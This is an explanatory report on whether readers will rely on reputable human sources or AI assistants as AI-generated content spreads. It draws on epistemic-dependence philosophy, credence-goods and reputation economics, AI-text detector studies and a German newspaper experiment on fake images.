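# Human Sources or AI Assistants: Whom People Will Rely On as Generated Content Spreads

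## Who people rely on for what they cannot check themselves

An information intermediary is a person, organisation or system that selects, checks or explains information for other people. News outlets, fact-checkers and experts have long done this work. AI assistants, meaning conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as the AI answers in search engines, now do it too. In the same few years, generated content (text, images, audio or video that an AI model produced) has become cheap to produce, and readers often cannot tell it from human work. People therefore have more information to sort, with fewer clues to help them. It is not yet clear whether they will rely on reputable humans, assistants or some combination to sort it for them.

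A reader who comes across a post about a "killer vaccine" against COVID-19 could look for a newspaper report, search a fact-checker's archive or ask an assistant. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper on AI and misinformation, uses the phrase "killer vaccine" as its model case, partly because true information can mislead. The European Medicines Agency does list deaths after vaccination, about one for every 100,000 doses.

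Whether the reader relies on a person or an AI assistant, that source has to select, verify and explain. Selecting means deciding which claims and figures deserve attention, such as the agency's total rather than one family's story. Verifying means checking that the agency published that number. Explaining means telling the reader what the number shows. For example, a death after vaccination was not necessarily caused by the vaccine, and calling the vaccine a "killer" holds it to a standard of safety that people seldom apply elsewhere. Front-page editors mostly select, fact-checkers mostly verify, and family doctors mostly explain. An AI assistant tends to do all three in one answer, and the reader sees the explanation but little of the selection or verification.

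### Epistemic dependence

Philosophers call the reader's position epistemic dependence. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began by listing things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburetor. In his analysis, person A has evidence for a proposition. Person B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig argued that B's belief in the proposition is rational even if B could never carry out A's inquiry, judge its merits or follow its reasoning. He thought it absurd to conclude otherwise, because people's beliefs would then become less rational as their culture learned more.

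B's reasons, though, are about A and add nothing to the case for the proposition itself, so a chain of people citing one another is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. A hundred web pages repeating a claim are therefore worth very little if nobody behind any of them looked into it. Text generators make such pages easy to produce.

A layperson can check one expert by asking another, but Hardwig replied that this has "only extended and refined" the reliance, since the layperson now depends on the second expert. He also accepted that someone who does not know an expert's reasons, or why they are good ones, cannot determine whether that person really is an expert. A layperson who asks good questions will catch only the more obvious quacks, he wrote, and finding the best experts is an "often excruciating practical problem". He left that problem for later, but it is the main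 one for the choice between newspapers and AI assistants, because people will rely on somebody and it matters which signs they use to decide whom.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) extend Hardwig's argument to AI. They reason that nobody has time to master every subject, so people have always relied on scientists and journalists, and may now rely on AI agents that in turn consult other AI agents. This longer chain makes the original sources harder to see.

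### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists have studied the same problem among buyers. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before paying (the cut of a coat), from experience goods, whose quality a buyer can judge only after using them (a tin of tuna). In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after use. Car repair is the usual example, because an owner whose car runs again still does not know whether it needed the new part.

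Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that economists use the term "credence good" in two senses. In one, the buyer cannot tell which quality would suit their needs, as with medical treatment. In the other, the buyer cannot easily tell what they got, as with food sold as organic. Expert advice fits the first sense and news mostly fits the second, because the reader pays for a process (someone phoned the ministry, someone read the trial data) that leaves no trace they could inspect.

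Some information is easier to judge. A weather forecast is an experience good, because people can check it against the next day's weather. But most readers of a report on a distant war or a closed cabinet meeting never get a chance to check it. Even personal experience can help little. Someone who takes the "killer vaccine" and feels fine has learned almost nothing about a risk of one in 100,000.

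Some sellers of credence goods exploit this information gap, but not all do. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe an experiment in which undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides in Athens, travelling the same routes at almost the same time while posing as a local, a Greek from out of town or an English-speaking foreigner. Drivers took both kinds of outsider on longer detours than they took locals on. They overcharged foreigners on 23% of rides and Greek speakers on 6%. They charged the other 77% of foreigners the correct fare, even though they would probably never meet them again.

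In theory, given the right price structure, either liability or verifiability keeps such a seller honest. Liability means the seller must deliver something that meets the buyer's need, and verifiability means the buyer can see what was delivered, as when a mechanic hands over the worn part. A newspaper reader seldom has either, so the paper's reputation is mainly what keeps it honest.

### How much of what people read is generated

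The best count for news comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025, and ran each through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It labeled about 9.1% of the articles as wholly (5.2%) or partly (3.9%) AI-generated. The share was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Even at the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, though, the detector flagged about 4.5% of opinion pieces, compared with 0.7% of other articles, and many of the flagged pieces came from guest contributors.

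Readers had almost no way of knowing whether an article had been written with AI. In a hand-checked sample of 200 flagged articles, only seven included any disclosure of AI use. An article by a human reporter can also contain AI-generated text. One article that passed as human-written contained a quotation that looked generated, which the person quoted had probably supplied.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tests detectors on 1,000 US news articles and op-eds from 10–11 November 2026. A later version of Pangram labelled 188 of them (18.8%) as AI. The paper used this sample to compare detectors, so the figure does not show that the newspaper rate has doubled.

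The largest study of the wider web is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that by the end of that period, about 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

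Generated text is much more common in some parts of the web than in others. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-linked sites link to them, and found generated text on 11.6% of pages in the highest-ranked group and 27.5% in the lowest, which is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The share was around 6% on .gov and .edu addresses and 29.5% on .com. A reader who sticks to the sites of established institutions therefore sees much less generated text than the average suggests. The study leaves out pages behind logins and pages with under 500 characters of text, so it doesn't cover social media posts, where many people get their news.

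Another 2026 study of the same archive, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, compared with the 33% that Visokay and colleagues found. Both teams used Pangram's open model and counted old pages along with new ones, so the age of the pages does not explain the gap. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's errors while Bestvater and colleagues reported raw flags, but that seems to explain only a little of the difference. If the detector misses a bit over a quarter of generated text, as it did on one English benchmark, and wrongly flags about 1% of human pages, the corrected figure rises from 10% to roughly 13%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from which pages each team included and what threshold each used to flag a page. Neither number is a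 very reliable estimate of how much of the web is AI-written.

Estimates for newly published pages are higher and agree rather better:

- Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, put the generated or AI-assisted share of new English-language websites at roughly 35% by mid-2025, using the Internet Archive.
- The methodology notes to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* also give 35%, for pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they are not a random subset.
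- Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from a marketing agency, gives about 50% for new articles and listicles. That share has been flat since early 2025, possibly because such articles do badly in search results.

### How far to trust the detectors

All of these figures depend on software that estimates from patterns in the wording whether AI wrote a text. Such software rarely mislabels human writing in long English news text. The detector Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write one, so false alarms cannot account for a rate of 9%. When Russell and colleagues ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles, its results matched 98.4% of Pangram's human labels but only 78.4% of its AI labels. They attribute the gap mainly to texts of mixed authorship.

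Detectors perform worse on less familiar kinds of text. The open model caught 36% of the generated text in a non-English benchmark, and it wrongly flagged 28.5% of older pages that mixed English with another language. Some tools are very unreliable on very short texts. Dolezal and colleagues found that one detector, Binoculars, caught 62% of generated texts of ten words or fewer but also flagged 35% of human ones. Light use of AI is also hard to detect. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) classed 11.2% of a set of medical articles from March 2025 as containing AI text, but its detector caught only 40% of the papers whose authors had said they used a language model.

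The studies are also less independent than they look, because all the web and newspaper counts above use some version of Pangram, and several of the newspaper study's authors work for the company that makes it. Visokay and colleagues found that two Pangram models tend to miss the same texts, so checking a text with a second Pangram model adds little to the first result.

Detector errors partly cancel out in a count of a million pages, but they can make a judgement about a single page wrong. When Pew Research Center compared two Pangram models page by page, they agreed 96% of the time, but two detectors that label most pages human will agree on most pages by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.61. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had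 flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. A detector will not settle the matter for the prize's judges, or for a reader who doubts an article.

### Four ways trust could move

Trust may concentrate on reputable humans. If any unfamiliar page might be generated, readers have more reason to rely on a name they know. They would visit and pay for outlets they recognise, and the gap between known and unknown publishers would widen as generated pages multiplied. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* favours many human intermediaries who contest one another's claims over a single AI that regulates them all. Its main argument is that relying on such an AI is circular, because its designers must know that the flagging process is reliable to know that the flagged claims are false, and must know that those claims are false to know that the process is reliable. This argument is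 persuasive for disputed questions but less so where independent evidence settles the matter, since designers can test a system on those cases. It also does not obviously rule out several assistants that compete and correct one another.

Trust could instead move to the assistants. People would accept an assistant's answer without looking further, and would side with it when it disagreed with a newspaper. Around half of US adults already use chatbots, but even heavy use would not by itself show that trust had moved. People rely on a source when they act on its answers, whether or not they trust it, as many commuters rely on a bus company they complain about.

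People might also reach human sources through assistants, which would add a link to Hardwig's chain but leave a reporter or scientist at the end of it. In that case, we would expect answers to get worse where reporting declines or publishers block the assistants, and users to care which outlets an answer cites. Researchers could test whether users still rely on those sources or now trust only the assistant by replacing a respected outlet's name with an obscure one and measuring whether readers' confidence changes.

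People may instead stop trusting anything. Dolezal and colleagues call this "reality apathy" when people discount all online information, and the "liar's dividend" when someone exploits that doubt to dismiss a true report as fake. If so, belief in true stories should fall along with belief in false ones, even at outlets that publish no generated content.

To withdraw, people need only believe that false information is spreading, and that belief is already common. Dolezal and colleagues surveyed roughly 300 US adults, and most said they were encountering false information more often as AI content spread. The same team's fact-check found no significant rise in false claims, but it was small, with 50 checkers reading five articles each, or at most 250 articles to cover 33 months. Russell and colleagues found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic,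 in 41 of 100 news articles labelled AI and 5 of 100 labelled human. The public may therefore be partly right, at least about newspapers.

A society, or even one person, can follow several patterns at once. Someone can pay for a newspaper's political coverage, ask an assistant about a rash, and refuse to believe any video of a politician.

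## How reputation keeps an unverifiable source honest

A newspaper whose readers cannot check its stories could save money by doing less reporting while charging the same price. Economists have studied this temptation mostly among doctors and mechanics, who decide what a customer needs and then sell it. Much of what they found about when such sellers stay honest also applies to news outlets, experts and AI assistants.

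### The credence-goods model

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out the standard model. A customer has either a minor problem, which a cheap treatment will fix, or a major one, which needs an expensive treatment, and knows only the odds of each. The expert diagnoses the problem, provides one of the two treatments and sends a bill. Because the expensive treatment fixes both problems, a customer who receives it cannot tell whether the cheap one would have worked. The customer discovers a mistake only if the problem was major and the treatment was cheap.

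The expert can cheat in three ways, each of which has a counterpart in information.

| Fault | At the garage | From a source of information |
|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | An engine that needs replacing gets an oil change | A disputed claim that needs several interviews gets a rewritten press release |
| Overtreatment | A car that needs oil gets a new engine | A question with a one-line answer gets a long commissioned report |
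| Overcharging | A car that needs oil gets oil, and the bill lists a new engine | A routine announcement appears as the outlet's own investigation |

An expert can also undertreat and overcharge at once. An article that nobody researched can carry a reporter's byline and a "fact-checked" label, so the reader pays for research that was never done. Text generators make this easier because they can produce an article that looks researched without taking up a writer's time. Readers are also less likely to detect the problem than car owners, who at least notice when the engine still won't start after a repair.

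Bad advice is common where the adviser profits from it. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a Swiss study in which 50 of 180 dentists recommended treatment to a patient who needed none. In an Indian study it cites, insurance agents recommended a suitable product as little as 5% of the time and tended to favour products that paid higher commissions.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, liability rules out undertreatment and verifiability rules out overcharging. They proved that either condition is enough for honest service if customers are alike and stay with the expert who diagnosed them.

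Verifiability keeps experts honest through prices. Suppose the cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and the expensive one 6. At prices of 6 and 10, the expert earns 4 either way and has no reason to give the wrong treatment. At prices of 6 and 8, the expert earns 4 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one, so a selfish expert always gives the cheap one. Customers can work this out from the price list, so experts do best by offering equal margins. Under liability, the expert has to fix the problem and gains nothing from unnecessary work, and customers get the right treatment at what amounts to a single price.

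A newspaper subscription also has a single price, but usually without the liability. The reader pays the same whether a story took a month or ten minutes to produce, so the publisher has a reason to prefer the quicker ones. A flat monthly fee for an AI assistant creates a similar incentive, since a long search costs the company more than a quick answer.

Both safeguards are hard to apply to information. A court can enforce a liability rule only if it can establish whether the service worked, and Kerschbamer and Sutter point out that a court can hardly verify even whether a patient's headache has gone. They add that sellers can fake verification, as when a mechanic shows the customer worn parts from a different car. Similarly, a footnote on a web page can cite a real document that does not support the claim, and only a reader who opens the document will find out.

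### Which safeguards worked in the laboratory

In 2011 Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the model on 936 students. Groups of four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds, with the same treatment costs of 2 and 6. Each buyer had an even chance of needing the expensive treatment. A treatment that worked was worth 10 to the buyer, and anyone who did not trade received 1.6.

The researchers switched four features on and off in every combination, which made 16 versions of the market. The features were liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. With reputation, buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before, but they did not learn how that seller had treated others. With competition, they could choose among all four sellers. The table gives seven of these versions. Undertreatment is the share of buyers who needed the expensive treatment but got the cheap one, and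 efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that participants obtained.

| Features of the market | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 14% |
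| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 36% | 46% |

Liability made by far the largest difference. Verifiability alone had almost no effect, contrary to the theory. Sellers offered equal margins in only about 4% of cases, and even then they overtreated up to 40% of the time. The researchers think this is because many sellers cared how their earnings compared with the buyer's, not only about their own profit. Sellers most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which would split the gains evenly if everyone were honest but reward undertreatment. Competition cut the average price from about 7.1 to 5.4 and drew in more buyers, but it did not make sellers more honest.

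Where no other safeguard applied, reputation cut overcharging from 88% to 62% and brought in more buyers, but undertreatment did not fall. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter suggest that the chance to recognise a seller may have made buyers too trusting. Readers could likewise trust a familiar news outlet too much. The results were better in markets with verifiability, where adding both reputation and competition raised efficiency from 16% to 46%. Buyers there could see what they had received, remember who sold it and go elsewhere. Publishing documents and data may therefore do little to make a news outlet more honest unless its readers can also switch to another.

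The experiment probably understates the effect of reputation outside the laboratory. Everyone knew that trade would end after round 16, so sellers gained little from a good reputation near the end. Buyers often could not tell that a seller had cheated them. Reputation had much larger effects in earlier experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, in which buyers always found out. Some sellers needed no incentive, since 27% of those in the market without safeguards gave the right treatment in every round.

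### When a good name is worth keeping

A reputation keeps a seller honest only if it is worth more than the seller could gain by cheating. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, turned this observation into a theory. They assumed that no court enforces promises of quality and that every buyer hears about any cheating at once. They found that even then, ordinary competition fails to keep quality high, because it pushes the price down to the cost of production and leaves an honest seller no future profit to lose. So buyers expect to be cheated and will pay only for the lowest quality.

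A price above cost gives a trusted seller a reason to stay honest, because it would lose the extra profit, called its reputation premium, if buyers caught it cheating. Sellers can put more at stake by spending on things that have no value outside the business, so Klein and Leffler treat heavy advertising as a sign that a seller means to keep its promises. In 1983 Carl Shapiro added that a new seller has to offer good quality at a low price until buyers learn to trust it, and that the later premium repays this early loss.

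A simple version of the condition allows for cheating that goes unnoticed. Let π be the profit a source makes in each period while readers trust it, and let g be the one-time gain from cheating, such as the wages saved by inventing an interview. Let q be the chance that readers find out, in which case they leave for good. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit next period. All profits from next period onwards are then worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which adds up to δπ/(1−δ). A source that cheats loses this sum with probability q, so it stays honest if

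q·δπ/(1−δ) ≥ g.

Suppose a source earns a profit of π = 10 per period, has a discount factor of δ = 0.9, and can gain g = 20 by cheating. Its future profits are worth 90. If the chance of discovery is q = 0.5, the expected loss from cheating is 45, which is more than the gain, so the source stays honest. If q = 0.1, the expected loss is only 9 and the source cheats. Keeping it honest at that q would require raising π to about 22. Late discovery also weakens the incentive. Even with q = 0.5, a ten-period delay before readers find out reduces the expected loss to about 16, which is less than the gain.

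Reputation can keep a source honest even if not every reader checks its claims. According to *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, which builds on Klein and Leffler's model, sellers may keep quality high if a few discerning buyers can see it, or if all buyers spot flaws some of the time. Newspapers print the same article for specialists as for everyone else, so a specialist who catches an error protects other readers too. Assistants answer each user separately, so this protection is weaker.

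### What a flood of fakes does to the incentive

Generated content could lower q, because fact-checkers would have more claims to check with the same staff, and a publisher accused of inventing a story could dismiss the evidence as fake. Generated content could also raise π, because readers who worry about fakes may pay more for a name they trust. If g and δ stay the same, only the product of q and π matters, and in the example it must be at least 2.2.

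Suppose fakes reduce q from 0.5 to 0.1. If π rises from 10 to 15, the product falls from 5 to 1.5, and a source that used to be honest starts to cheat. If π rises to 25 instead, the product is 2.5 and the source stays honest. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether more fakes make trusted sources more or less honest, because that depends on how much harder cheating becomes to detect and how much more readers will pay.

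The gain from cheating, g, is probably higher than it was, because an outlet no longer has to pay someone to write an invented article. If g doubled to 40, the product of q and π would also have to double to keep the outlet honest. But tools that compare a story with public records in seconds could raise q.

A higher premium is also a weaker safeguard against cheating by a publisher than by a manufacturer. A cheat collects the higher price too, and can sell more while the deception lasts. Klein and Leffler show that a large enough premium still deters cheating as long as cheating does not increase sales too much. At an interest rate of 5%, the extra sales can be up to 20 times an honest firm's sales. Few manufacturers could expand that fast, but a false story online can reach many times a site's usual audience at almost no extra cost.

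Klein and Leffler also assume that buyers know who sold them the product and that a seller who cheats cannot return to the same trade under a new name. These assumptions fit a century-old newspaper much better than a website whose owner can register a new address for a few dollars. When readers cannot tell one small site from another, each site's fakes damage the reputation of all of them, and an honest newcomer has little chance of earning a premium. Reputation therefore favours established names, even when a newcomer's work is just as good.

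Reputation keeps a source honest only if the source expects customers to notice bad work and leave. High profits from being trusted are not enough, as the failure of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis showed.

### Slanting towards what readers believe

Readers who cannot check a report may judge it by how plausible it sounds. If a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably suspect that the paper has poor sources. Editors who want to look accurate may then hold the story back even if they believe it. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, showed that this can produce slanted news even when readers want only the truth and publishers want only profit. (This is Jesse Shapiro, not Carl.)

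In their model, an event has two possible outcomes and readers think one of them more likely. Some outlets are excellent and always know the truth, while ordinary outlets have evidence that is sometimes wrong. Readers do not know which kind of outlet they are reading. Suppose they give the expected outcome a 70% chance, and an ordinary outlet's evidence is right 80% of the time. From the readers' point of view:

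- An excellent outlet will report the expected outcome 70% of the time.
- An honest ordinary outlet will report it only 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), because its errors more often point towards the unexpected outcome.

An unexpected report therefore makes an outlet look ordinary. If readers never learn the truth, ordinary outlets protect their reputations by matching the 70%, which requires them to report the expected outcome in about 21% of the cases where their evidence points against it. Better evidence reduces this slant, to about 12% when the evidence is right 90% of the time.

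Later feedback about the truth also reduces slant. An outlet that slants a report risks damaging its reputation when the facts come out, and if readers are likely enough to learn the facts, ordinary outlets report honestly. Competing outlets can supply this feedback by exposing one another's errors. In the model, outlets with the same owner and the same quality always confirm one another's reports, so adding more of them does not reduce slant. The number of sources a reader consults therefore matters less than whether those sources have separate reputations to protect.

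The evidence for the model is suggestive. When weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. But people also act on forecasts, so they have a separate reason to want accurate ones. Sports predictions are a better test, because fans have strong feelings and learn the result within days. *New York Times* sports editors showed no overall favouritism towards the two New York football teams between 1994 and 2000.

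Political news is harder for readers to check, and their trust in it varies with their politics. In a survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with fewer than 15% of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were over 35% of liberals and under 20% of conservatives. The two economists later compared the partisan phrases in US newspapers with political donations in the areas the papers served. *Is “media bias” just good business?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reported that papers seemed to fit their slant to their customers' politics. This pattern fits the model, but it would also appear if readers enjoyed news that agreed with them.

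Readers who punish surprising truths also make honesty less profitable. Suppose that in each period they abandon an honest source with probability f, because they mistake a true report for a false one. Cheating then raises the chance of losing them only from f to q, and even an honest source can expect a shorter future. The condition becomes

(q−f)·δπ/(1−δ(1−f)) ≥ g.

In the example with q = 0.5, setting f at 0.1 lowers the left side from 45 to about 19, just below the gain of 20, so the source cheats. If false accusations are common enough, whether because of partisan readers or faulty AI-text detectors, they can remove a publisher's reason to be honest.

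### How a novice can choose between experts

Reputation rewards honest sources only if people can recognise them. Hardwig left open how a layperson could do so. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records. Generated content weakens some of these much more than others.

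A novice usually cannot judge the technical steps of an argument, but may notice when one of two experts answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman accepted this as a fallible sign of greater knowledge. He gave less weight to speed and polish, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses have both. Language models can now write a fluent answer to almost any objection, so a novice reading a written debate can learn little about who is right from either polish or a ready reply.

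Agreement among experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. A novice who starts with no view either way and hears a claim from an expert who is right 80% of the time should be 80% confident in it. If a second expert, equally reliable and fully independent, makes the same claim, the novice's confidence should rise to about 94%. If the second expert merely repeats the first, it should stay at 80%. It should also stay at 80% if the second expert repeats only some of the first expert's claims but is just as likely to repeat the false ones as the true ones. A novice who cannot see that a thousand generated pages all restate one article may count them as a thousand independent experts.

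Credentials also depend on agreement, because a university or professional body certifies people who have mastered what its own experts accept. Anyone can put a false degree on a web page, but inserting one into the supposed issuer's records is much harder. A credential therefore remains useful if the novice, or someone acting for them, checks it with the issuer.

A source's interests are often easier to discover than its competence. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice could use that difference without understanding any oncology. This check works only if the funding is public, and an anonymous site can hide its owner. It also fails when a whole field shares the same bias.

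Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. A novice today cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly probably knows something others do not.

Track records can also be faked with little effort. The owner of 1,024 automated accounts could have each one make a different series of ten yes-or-no predictions. One account would get all ten right, and the owner could delete the rest. Goldman's answer to lucky guessing was that many expert tasks have far more than two possible answers, as when a doctor picks one drug out of thousands. The trick would then require many more accounts, but this does not help a reader who sees only invented successes. A record is most useful when someone other than the source has kept it,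 with predictions dated before the outcomes were known and failures included.

Readers are then left mainly with evidence that a source cannot produce by itself, such as an issuer's register, a funding disclosure that others can check or an archive kept by someone else. They have to trust whoever keeps the records, but this is often easier than judging the expert, because checking a date or a name takes no knowledge of medicine or physics.

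*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices should not try to settle technical disputes themselves, but doubts that judging the experts will reliably lead them to better-justified beliefs. This objection is strongest for a single dispute between strangers, where, as Goldman admitted, a novice will only occasionally know either side's record. It is weaker for a source that people use for years. Libraries keep old newspapers, so a critic can compare a newspaper's reports with what happened. An AI assistant's answers mostly stay in private conversations, so outsiders can build a comparable record only by repeatedly asking it the same questions and publishing the results.

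## Whether fake content raises demand for trusted outlets

Whether fake content makes trusted outlets more honest depends partly on how much more readers will pay for an outlet they trust. Fear of fakes could raise or lower that amount.

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) argue in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* that readers can trust a good newspaper less and still use it more, because its rivals get worse faster. They built a simple model of this and tested it with a large German newspaper.

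### When every source gets worse

In the model, readers want to learn the truth, and each outlet sends them a signal that contains some error. The variance of the signal measures how large those errors tend to be, and demand for an outlet falls as its variance rises. Generative AI exposes every outlet to the same added variance, Δ (delta), because fake pictures and invented quotations can reach any newsroom. A trustworthy outlet can catch some of these fakes, so its variance rises by only αΔ, where α (alpha) is the fraction of the added variance it lets through.

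As an example that is not from the paper, suppose a trusted newspaper has a variance of 1 and a rival website has a variance of 2. A source's precision is 1 divided by its variance, and a reader who combines independent reports as accurately as possible weights each one by its precision. The newspaper's precision is 1 and the website's is 0.5, so the newspaper gets 67% of the weight.

Now suppose AI adds Δ = 2 and the newspaper passes on a quarter of it (α = 0.25). The newspaper's variance rises to 1.5 and its precision falls to 0.67, while the website's variance rises to 4 and its precision falls to 0.25. The newspaper is less accurate than before, but its share of the weight has grown to 73%. The table shows what happens if the newspaper catches fewer fakes.

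| Share of added variance the newspaper lets through (α) | Newspaper's precision | Newspaper's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 73% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 62% |
| 1.00 | 0.33 | 57% |

The newspaper gains only if α is below the ratio of its starting variance to the website's, which here is 0.5. Before AI, its precision is twice the website's. Afterwards it is (2 + Δ)/(1 + αΔ) times the website's, which is more than 2 only when α is less than 0.5, whatever the size of Δ. The larger the newspaper's initial lead, the smaller α must be. If the website's variance had been 10, α would have to be below 0.1, because the same added error reduces the precision of a very accurate source by a larger proportion.

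Whether the newspaper gains a larger share of the weight also depends on whether the reader has a good alternative that fakes don't affect. Suppose the reader has a well-informed friend whose precision is 1 both before and after fakes spread. The newspaper's share then falls from 40% to 35%, even with α at 0.25, because the reader relies more on the friend.

Campante and colleagues also let outlets choose α, at a cost, and set their own prices. When misinformation increases, outlets generally spend more on checking, and the better outlets spend the most. Trusted outlets can charge more and still sell more, while less trusted ones have to cut their prices. That would raise the reputation premium that keeps a trusted outlet honest. But readers in the model respond to each outlet's actual accuracy, whereas real readers can only guess how many fakes a newsroom catches.

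### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

In February and March 2025, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, invited subscribers by email and 1% of its website visitors by pop-up to take a short picture quiz. The 17,199 people who took it each got one of two versions at random.

The AI version showed three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-generated image. Participants had to say whether the left picture, the right picture, both or neither was AI-generated. The other version showed only real photographs, including the ones the researchers had used as models for the AI images, and participants had to say which countries the photographs came from. Both groups spent about four minutes on a quiz from the same newspaper with very similar pictures, but only one group experienced how hard it is to spot a fake.

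People taking the AI version got 28% of the answers right, barely more than the 25% they would get by guessing among the four options. Only 207 of roughly 8,500 got all three right. People taking the country version got 88% of the answers right.

| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz, compared with the country quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | Up 0.31 standard deviations |
| Trust in news outlets and platforms | Down 0.05 standard deviations |
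| Amount people said they would pay for the newspaper | No clear change |
| Daily visits to the newspaper's pages over the next three days | Up 2.5% |
| Subscribers remaining after five months | Up about 1.1 percentage points |

Trust fell even in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, though only by about 0.02 points from an average of 2.91 out of 3. It also fell for the public broadcasters, the tabloid *Bild* and three social media platforms. Visits and subscriptions to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* still rose, as the model predicts for an outlet that detects enough fake content.

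The change in subscriptions matters more for the newspaper's income. After five months, about 4% of subscribers in the comparison group had left, compared with about 3% of those who took the AI quiz, so attrition was roughly a third lower. Campante and colleagues estimate that the extra retention is worth €456,000 a year, or about €1.60 for each of the newspaper's 285,000 online subscribers. But they could follow the subscriptions of only 6,158 people, and the difference amounts to fewer than 40 of them. Allowing for chance, the true reduction in attrition could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

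An earlier version of the paper, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), reported a fall in trust of 0.1 standard deviations, twice the later figure, probably because the two versions scaled trust differently. Trust in a single outlet fell by about 0.05 of that outlet's standard deviation, while the combined trust index fell by about 0.09 of its own. The 2025 abstract also reported a 1.1% rise in retention, while the 2026 version reports 1.1 percentage points. These are nearly the same because about 96% of subscribers stay anyway.

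Readers who found the quiz hard account for most of the response. In *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, a summary of the earlier version for a publishers' trade body, Price (2025) reported that those who struggled most would pay 3.5% more for a subscription. In the 2026 results, their visits rose by about 2.6% over five days, while visits by other readers barely changed. But difficulty with the quiz was not randomly assigned, so these readers may have differed in other ways too.

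### How far the result stretches

About 94% of the participants already subscribed, so the experiment is mostly about keeping customers and provides very little evidence on whether fear of fakes attracts new ones. The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations among both light and heavy readers, but it increased heavy readers' visits by about 2% and had no effect on light readers' visits. Worry about fakes seems to strengthen existing reading habits, with no evidence here that it creates new ones.

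Readers who normally took little interest in politics responded more than those who followed it closely. Their concern rose by more, and they read about 8% more of the newspaper's political and economic coverage. Sports reading did not change in any group. This contrast is good evidence for the model's mechanism, since readers have more reason to worry about fakes in political news than in sports news.

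The timing fits less well. The effect on visits faded over about three weeks, while the gap in subscriptions kept widening, from 0.4 points after two months to 1.2 after five. A February 2026 follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no lasting change in concern or trust. If concern wears off, it can't be what keeps people subscribing. Perhaps the quiz made some of them value the newspaper more just when they were thinking of cancelling. It could also have worked partly as an advertisement, since it showed readers both how convincing fakes are and that the newspaper knows about them.

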